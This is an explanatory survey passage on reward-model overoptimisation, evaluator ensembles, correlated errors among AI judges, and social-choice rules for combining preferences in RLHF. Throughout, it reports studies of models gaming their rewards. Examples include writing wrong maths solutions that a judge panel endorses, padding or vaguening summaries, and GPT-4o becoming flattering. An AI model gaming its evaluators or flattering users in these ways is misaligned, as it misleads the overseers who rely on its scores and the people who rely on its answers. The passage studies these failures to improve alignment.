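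### How a mistake becomes a habit

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Mistakes do harm when they favour some answers over others.

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of faulty answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator scores it 0.5 points above all other answers, which it scores equally. Before training, these faulty answers hardly affect the average score. But in the closed-form solution with β = 0.05, their share rises from 0.1% to 96%. The same thing can happen without training. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), that answer is faulty 63% of the time.

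Rewriting a prompt to score better with an evaluator can also exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Wahi describes a case in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge's check from 23% to 80% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising an evaluator's score past the point where real quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised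 a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a is the early rate of improvement and b is how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that rate. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, or the best of about 150 answers, where it is 1 point higher than at the start. Picking the best of 22,000 reduces the gain to 0.75 points. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results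 for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but a KL penalty didn't help in the same way. Its effect resembled stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Simple random noise can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. When noise and quality have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The fall must have another cause, such as the proxy making larger mistakes on the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

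DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

### Combining reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with open models and groups of proxies, known as ensembles. For each ensemble, they usually trained five reward models on the same data, varying the random starting values and the order of examples. In some runs, they also reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

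They compared three ways of combining the scores. Averaging takes the mean, worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, and a disagreement penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies them to invented scores, with half the variance as the penalty:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 0.6 from every model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
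| A poor answer that fools one model | 0.4 from four, 2.0 from one | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A poor answer that fools every model | 0.9 from every model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging lets one badly mistaken model outweigh four good ones. The other two rules prevent this, but none of the three helps when every model makes the same mistake.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, averaging, worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty all beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced quality.

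These ensembles had an easy task in one respect, because a single gold model had supplied all the preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, so much of what each had learned was specific to it.

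Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with such an ensemble beat the supervised fine-tuned model 90% of the time, with a larger reward model scoring the outputs. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded quality, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, although preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When they rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. They suggest that training leads to answers very different from those in the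 original comparisons, and that all the reward models extrapolate to these answers in the same mistaken way.

Running several reward models also takes a lot of computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' internal weights into a single reward model, which takes no more computation to run than any of its members. In reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, a model trained with this average won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, delayed the decline in quality.

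Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several reward models, a method they call WARM, reduces the memorisation of wrong labels, while averaging the models' scores does not. However, WARM only works when the models share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models make more similar mistakes than models pretrained separately. WARM is therefore probably better at removing errors caused by noisy labels than errors inherited from pretraining.

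### How many independent judges a panel is worth

AI judges from different companies should be more independent than copies of one reward model. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much and showed less bias towards particular models.

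Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much such a panel can achieve. Suppose that each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J]

The average of J independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/J. Comparing the two gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would be equally accurate:

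J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1) · ρ]

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 9/5.8, or about 1.6. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than 1.7 independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
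| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Lowering the correlation between judges helps more than adding judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much independent information as nine with a correlation of 0.4.

The remaining error matters more when a system searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if large errors are rare enough, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most about √(2v · log K), where v is the variance of the panel's average error. The bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a request. With a correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors, replacing one judge with nine lowers v by 36%. The bound for the best of 1,270 answers with nine judges then equals the bound for the best of 100 with one judge, so searching about 13 times as many answers cancels the reduction.

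They also tested every possible panel of five real evaluators on school mathematics problems. The full panel overrated its chosen answers less than single evaluators did, and its choices were correct about three percentage points more often. No method of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test gives little evidence about stronger systems.

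### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

If nine judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, the essay may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge added 3 points for its confident tone. The scores are identical either way, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

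The formulas show what disagreement does measure. Split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is unique to that judge and independent of the rest. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Errors that all the judges share don't affect how much they disagree, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Judges can disagree a great deal while their average is accurate, if most of their errors are independent.

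Detecting a shared mistake requires an outside check, such as a known answer or a person's careful assessment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics by rewarding it when an evaluator judged its answer correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the true answers. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the failure.

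They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the panel endorsed. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and all were fairly small, so a stronger and more independent panel might have prevented the collapse for longer. When a single evaluator was given the correct answers to 1% of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly, and with 10% it remained stable.

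Creative writing has no answer key, and a second AI judge is a poor substitute for one. Afrin and Shihab held out two judges from different model families to check the panels. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests. Mistakes in the outside check also enter every judge's measured error at once, so they look exactly like a mistake that the whole panel shares. Two outside checks with independent errors can correct for this, but they would be difficult to find for stories.

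### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between nine leading models from seven families. On two sets of questions, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each of these questions, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct. On a fourth set, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers to a request.

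| Task | Effective judges | Panel | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing a hypothesis | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Comparing answers (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their mistakes from 0.39 to 0.46. Established methods of weighting the votes, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated mistakes.

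Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. People's errors are also correlated, though less so. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the first three tasks. The best single judge often beat the panel, but a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which judge to pick, so a panel can still be a sensible choice.

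Other research also finds that models make the same mistakes. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and co-authors, which studied more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Afrin and Shihab cite similar evidence from *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and co-authors.

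Choosing judges from different companies helps more on some tasks than others. In Kohli's study, the average correlation on MNLI was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and each of the three most similar pairs contained judges from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.34 between families and 0.53 within them. The 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

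Adding more models brings little further improvement. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the three kinds of question that Kohli took from the 100-person dataset. When they counted only whether each judge matched the correct label, the panel was worth about two independent votes. The panel reproduced the split of human opinion, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another, about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would. Extrapolating the trend suggests that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth at most four people.

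Choosing panel members for their differences was more useful, apparently because the most accurate judges made many of the same errors. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members, all from the top six, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy. The panels' errors became 25% to 56% more diverse on the study's measure, their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and they matched human opinion more closely in every case.

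There is also evidence that judges can differ considerably. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models score their own and one another's explanations of the risks of different types of merchant, on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points higher than the other judges did on average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 points higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs about 0.3 points lower. Hiding the writers' names reduced these biases by about a quarter.

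Averaging several judges should therefore help against self-preference, since each model favours or marks down different work. But the same study also found that the AI judges shared a bias towards leniency, scoring on average 0.46 points higher than 26 payment-industry experts. Comparing the judges only with each other could not have revealed this. If the leniency were equal for every explanation, it wouldn't change which one scores highest.

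Most of these studies use tasks with a short list of possible labels, and correlations might be higher or lower when models judge stories or essays. All six evaluators tested on the debate essays discussed earlier tended to favour arguments that other writers had also made, which suggests that they share this taste. A panel of those six would probably favour such arguments too.

### A panel still produces one score

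Averaging evaluators' scores changes the reward but not the training objective, so small gaps between the averaged scores can still become large differences in probability. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as an ensemble grows, the result of training against it approaches the result of training against its members' average reward. If the members share a bias, the trained model will have it too.

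A panel can still preserve some variety when the gaps come from random mistakes. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, and a single judge typically scores one of them 0.1 points too high relative to the other. With β = 0.01, the panel's size and independence make a large difference:

| Evaluator | Typical gap in score | Ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.100 | 22,000 to 1 |
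| Nine judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.080 | 3,000 to 1 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.033 | 28 to 1 |

If all the judges instead share a preference of 0.1 points for the more familiar answer, the ratio is 22,000 to 1 however many judges there are. The ratio is the same if one answer really is 0.1 points better and the panel measures this perfectly. So a panel can make the target more accurate without making the model any less narrow.

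Some ways of combining scores may discourage unusual answers. Suppose five judges all give a conventional poem 0.7, and give a stranger one 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The strange poem has the higher average, 0.76, but worst-case scoring ranks it lower because one judge gave it 0.5. A large enough penalty for disagreement would also rank it lower. These rules protect against answers that fool one judge, but they also penalise answers that one judge fails to appreciate.

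Panels could also make different developers' models more alike. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.6, the average errors of two separate panels of nine have a correlation of about 0.93, because averaging mostly cancels the errors unique to each judge and keeps the ones they share. Two developers who each switched from one judge to a panel of nine would therefore train towards more similar targets, even if their panels had no judges in common.

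Behaviour can still narrow when training combines several scores. GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025, although OpenAI was training it with several reward signals. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined several quality measures into one reward. Giving syntax 60% of the weight made a Llama model settle into a narrow range of outputs, most of which broke the syntax rules. Its syntax score was 0.66, compared with 0.93 under another version of the reward. The signals in both cases measured different qualities, so neither case tests a panel of judges assessing the same thing.

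Eisenstein and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained an assistant for helpfulness and counted how many of its answers were lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so people had shown no clear preference for lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% with three of the five reward models used separately and also about 50% with the ensemble, so averaging did not prevent the format from spreading. This result concerns only the form of the answers, which could still have contained many different ideas. Researchers could test that by comparing the number of ideas in answers from models trained against each reward model separately with the number in answers from a model trained against the average.

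## How to combine evaluators who disagree

Averaging several evaluators' scores makes sense when they are trying to measure the same thing and make different mistakes. If they want different things, there may be no correct score for the average to approach, and the developer has to decide how much each person's wishes should count. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, compares rules for combining preferences.

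Suppose 100 people use an assistant that can give one of two answers. Sixty of them value answer A at 1 point and answer B at 0. The other forty value A at 0 and B at 2. If everyone votes, A wins 60 to 40. But B gives more total satisfaction, 80 points compared with 60.

### Telling error from real disagreement

If 100 people vote 60–40 for A over B, the forty who chose B may not prefer it. The same result would be typical if twenty people wanted A and the other eighty had no opinion and picked at random. Asking everyone again would help, because people with settled preferences would repeat their answers, but about forty of the eighty who picked at random would change theirs.

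Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether people's answers reflect genuine preferences before combining them. Some people answer without having an opinion, some form one on the spot that depends on the question's wording, and some misread the task. To find such answers, the researchers suggest repeating questions, rewording them, reordering the options and comparing answers to related questions.

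Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same exchange. They attributed 25 to a lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to errors such as careless reading and only 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. This breakdown covers only inconsistent ratings, and the classification relied partly on whether the content seemed worth having an opinion about.

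In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, yet in 17% of cases the same person's ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, because consistent raters tended to give higher harm ratings.

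Filtering out inconsistent raters doesn't necessarily produce better verdicts. Someone who rates everything at 100 is consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary, so the filter may remove lenient raters who have real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Consistency tests also don't detect when raters understand a question differently. Two raters can pass every test even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. The remedy is to word the question more clearly.

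### What comparisons hide

Even if all 100 people have settled preferences, their votes don't show how strong those preferences are. If the forty valued B at 0.5 instead of 2, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but B's total would fall from 80 to 20.

Real choices are less predictable than this, and the unpredictability carries information, because under the Bradley-Terry formula people choose more consistently when the difference matters more to them. Let η measure how reliably people choose what they value more, so that

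P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−η · (value of A − value of B))]

With η = 1, each of the sixty chooses A 73% of the time and each of the forty chooses B 88% of the time, so B wins 51% of all comparisons. Once η exceeds about 1.3, A wins, because everyone's choices become predictable and the forty's stronger preference has little further effect.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that win rates based on one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly divided and feels strongly. They cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole range of preferences, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

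### Standard reward learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard reward learning amounts to a Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that ranks options by how well they do on average against the others. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the answers that raters compare it with.

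The proof is short. When a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, a small change to any answer's reward no longer improves the fit. This requires

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))]

where z is a randomly chosen comparison answer. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

With only A and B, the Borda count follows the vote and picks A. Now add C, a clumsier wording of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A. If people always choose the answer they prefer, the win rates are as follows:

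| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Adding a clumsier wording of A instead would have helped A. This weakness matters for language models because a narrow model writes many versions of the same answer, which can affect which idea earns the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Its guarantee assumes that people are almost indifferent between near-copies, which isn't true of B and C.

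Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training the reward model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so this step changes the winner back to A, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, which can make them rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof of this for reward models that are linear in fixed features.

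Borda counts also tend to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that this gives bland options an advantage. If so, reward learning could favour unremarkable answers even when no individual rater prefers them.

### What the other rules would choose

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no reward and instead looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any other model's answers. If people always choose the answer they prefer, and there is no KL penalty, the resulting model always gives A, with or without C, because A beats each rival by 60 to 40. The model mixes answers only when no single answer beats or ties with all the others. For example, if three equal groups rank three answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z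 and Z to X, so the model gives each answer a third of the time. But if one answer beats every rival by 51 to 49, the model gives only that answer, so Nash learning does not always prevent narrowing.

The table shows how each rule treats the 100 people, again assuming predictable choices and no KL penalty:

| Rule | Answer given | Average for the sixty | Average for the forty | Average for everyone |
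|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate or Nash learning | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Greatest total | B | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Mixture in proportion to support | A 60%, B 40% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A 67%, B 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Separate answers | A to the sixty, B to the forty | 1 | 2 | 1.40 |

The best-known argument for maximising total satisfaction is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose rationally between gambles, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities.

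The theorem gives no way to compare one person's points with another's. If a developer rescales everyone's values so that each person's preferred answer is worth 1, A now wins by 60 points to 40. If the developer instead asks people how much they care, the sixty who prefer A could exaggerate, claim that A is worth 2 to each of them, and win by 120 to 80.

A mixture can remove this incentive to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule called random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the example, it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when the rule picks that person. Preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues proposed, would also produce a 60–40 split if its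 reward model matched the vote. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 would give A 98% of the time if the reference model gave both answers equally often.

With this mixture, however, people get their preferred answer 52% of the time, less often than if the assistant always gave A. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total satisfaction while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the developer required an average satisfaction of at least 0.3 for the sixty, the best policy would give A 30% of the time and B 70%, and the average for everyone would be 0.74.

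Separate answers are much better for both groups, but the assistant has to know who wants which answer. If it identifies people's preferences correctly 80% of the time, the average falls from 1.40 to 1.12. Separate answers are still better than giving everyone B if the assistant is right more than 57% of the time. Another option is to show both answers and let people choose, which requires some extra reading.

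### The dispute over distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average satisfaction a training method can lose because it uses only comparisons. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average the method achieves. Always giving A in the example produces a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33.

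The analysis assumes that every person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same parameter η for everyone. The trained model must give everyone the same distribution of answers and stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. The main results also assume unlimited comparisons and consider one request at a time.

Some loss of average satisfaction is unavoidable. Suppose η = 4.6, so someone choosing between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority picks against it only a little more than half the time, so every comparison comes out about 50–50. The special answer therefore can't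 be identified from the win rates, although it gives 2.3 times as much average satisfaction as any other.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. With η = 4.6, the bound is about 2.34, so Nash learning always delivers at least 43% of the best possible average. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can be about η when η is large, which is roughly twice Nash learning's bound. It never exceeds the square of that bound. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. If raters see certain answers paired more often than chance would produce, it has no upper limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

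The exponential result depends on where the compared answers come from. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, which 96% of people value at 0.2, 0 and 1 respectively. The other 4% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve Z, perhaps because the answers come from another model that often writes it. With η = 4.6, Y beats Z 4.9% of the time, because the 4% strongly prefer it, and X beats Z 4.4% of the time. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X gives almost five times as much average satisfaction. If the reference model almost never writes Z, the KL limit prevents the trained model from switching to Z, and RLHF chooses Y over X. The wrong ranking of X and Y would do no harm if the trained model could give Z instead.

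In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this failure comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, rather than from RLHF itself. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training the language model. If the compared answers come from the reference model, distortion grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. If they don't, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η · B in a representative range of penalty strengths, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. B is about 7 for a thousandfold mismatch and about 14 for a millionfold one. The paper's plain-language summary therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

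The two papers, which share an author, Nika Haghtalab, don't contradict each other:

| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of RLHF | Standard rewards | Rewards with extreme values clipped |
| Source of compared answers in the main result about RLHF | Very unlike the reference model | The reference model, or a distribution with a limited mismatch |
| RLHF's worst case | At least exponential in η | Proportional to η if the sources match, and roughly to η · B if they don't |

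Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens when the distributions match. The remaining disagreement is about which conditions are typical. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own answers is close to the favourable case, while one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may not be. Nash learning has the stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on which comparisons the developer uses. But neither paper shows how much satisfaction real assistants lose, and average satisfaction can be high even when everyone gets the same answer and the minority gets no satisfaction from it.

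The same mathematics applies to the rankings on Chatbot Arena. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, and that the ranking can depend on which models the site pairs most often.

### Guarantees for groups

An assistant that knows something about its users can give different users different distributions of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended Nash learning's guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance. The groups can overlap, so one person might belong to the groups for parents, coffee experts and people over 50.

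One method keeps a separate distribution of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the distributions for the groups they belong to. After each comparison a user makes, it updates the distributions and weights for that user's groups. One comparison per person is enough. The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group is 1% of the population, the method needs ten times as many people in total as it would if that group were 10%.

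Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" In the second test, the model played people of different ages, education levels and tastes in writing. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 matches the best single distribution for that group:

| Method | Coffee | Explanations of the sky |
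|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing people's groups clearly helped. But Nash learning did worse than random choice for the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, because it raised the overall average at the expense of some groups. Random choice did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

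Brodkey and colleagues tested choices from a short list and did not train a language model. They simulated the comparisons from the ratings, assuming that each person always chose the option that person had rated higher, but the advantage remained when realistic noise was added. They chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, so the gains may be smaller with groups that predict tastes less well.

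### Keeping disagreement in the training target

Developers often don't know which groups matter or who belongs to them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids this problem by learning a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, about 60% of the reward models should score A higher. A developer could train a separate language model against each reward model, then pick a language model at random for each request or let users choose.

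A small set of reward models can match the raters closely, even if it leaves out extreme outliers. To keep the average mismatch below ε, the number of models only has to be proportional to 1/ε, so halving the error at most doubles the size of the set. Developers also use ensembles of reward models to improve accuracy, but in those ensembles disagreement between models is a sign of error.

A set of reward models can match how raters split on every comparison without any of the models resembling a real person. Suppose half the raters want long, formal answers and the other half want short, casual ones. A reward model that favours short, formal answers and another that favours long, casual ones would still match the even splits on length and formality. To learn which preferences go together, researchers need several comparisons from the same person.

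The method also preserves only the variety that comes from disagreement. If every rater likes rivers as metaphors for time, that preference will end up in every reward model. Even when the reward models disagree, each language model may settle on a single answer, so ten language models could produce as few as ten answers in total.

Population-proportional alignment keeps a single model but changes its target. As Brodkey and colleagues describe it, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2026), by Kihyun Kim and co-authors, seeks a mixture of answers that represents groups with different favourites in proportion to their size, while limiting how much people can gain by misreporting. In the example, the ideal would be A for 60% of requests and B for 40%. With more than two answers, comparisons alone may not determine the right shares. If people choose consistently and an answer loses to some rival 60% of the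 time, at most 40% of people can have it as their favourite, and possibly nobody does.

Personalised rewards go furthest, by giving each user their own reward function. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a separate model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn common components from everyone's data, as SharedRep-RLHF does, but then use a handful of choices to estimate how much each component matters to a single user rather than a group. These methods also suit people who are in the minority on some features but not others.

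These methods have different aims, so no single score can rank them. A fair comparison would use the same language model and the same people, and measure how satisfied each person is, how many different ideas the answers contain and how often the answers are wrong. A proportional mixture might do well on variety but badly on individual satisfaction, while a personalised model might satisfy each user but give them the same kind of answer every time.

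### The case against preserving every preference

Some disagreements should not affect the answer. If 30% of raters prefer the wrong dose of a medicine, a model that matches the raters' split will recommend it 30% of the time. Personalisation would be worse for people with the mistaken belief, since they would get the wrong dose every time. Methods that match raters' disagreements also reproduce carelessness, unless developers first remove careless answers such as the changing scores for "Hi there!"

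A request for help sabotaging a reactor should be refused whatever the user's tastes, and even *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that a shared standard may suit safety. But people disagree about which requests are harmful, as the PluriHarms ratings show. Someone still has to decide where a uniform rule applies, and its designers may mistake their own values for facts.

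Personalisation can also encourage flattery. If a person's choices favour agreement, a reward model fitted to them will learn to reward it. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering used ratings pooled from many users, and a personal reward model would have even fewer judgements from other people to counteract the flattery. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Responses might then vary more across users while each user sees less variety. Letting people choose the tone, length and level of detail, but not the facts, would reduce this risk.

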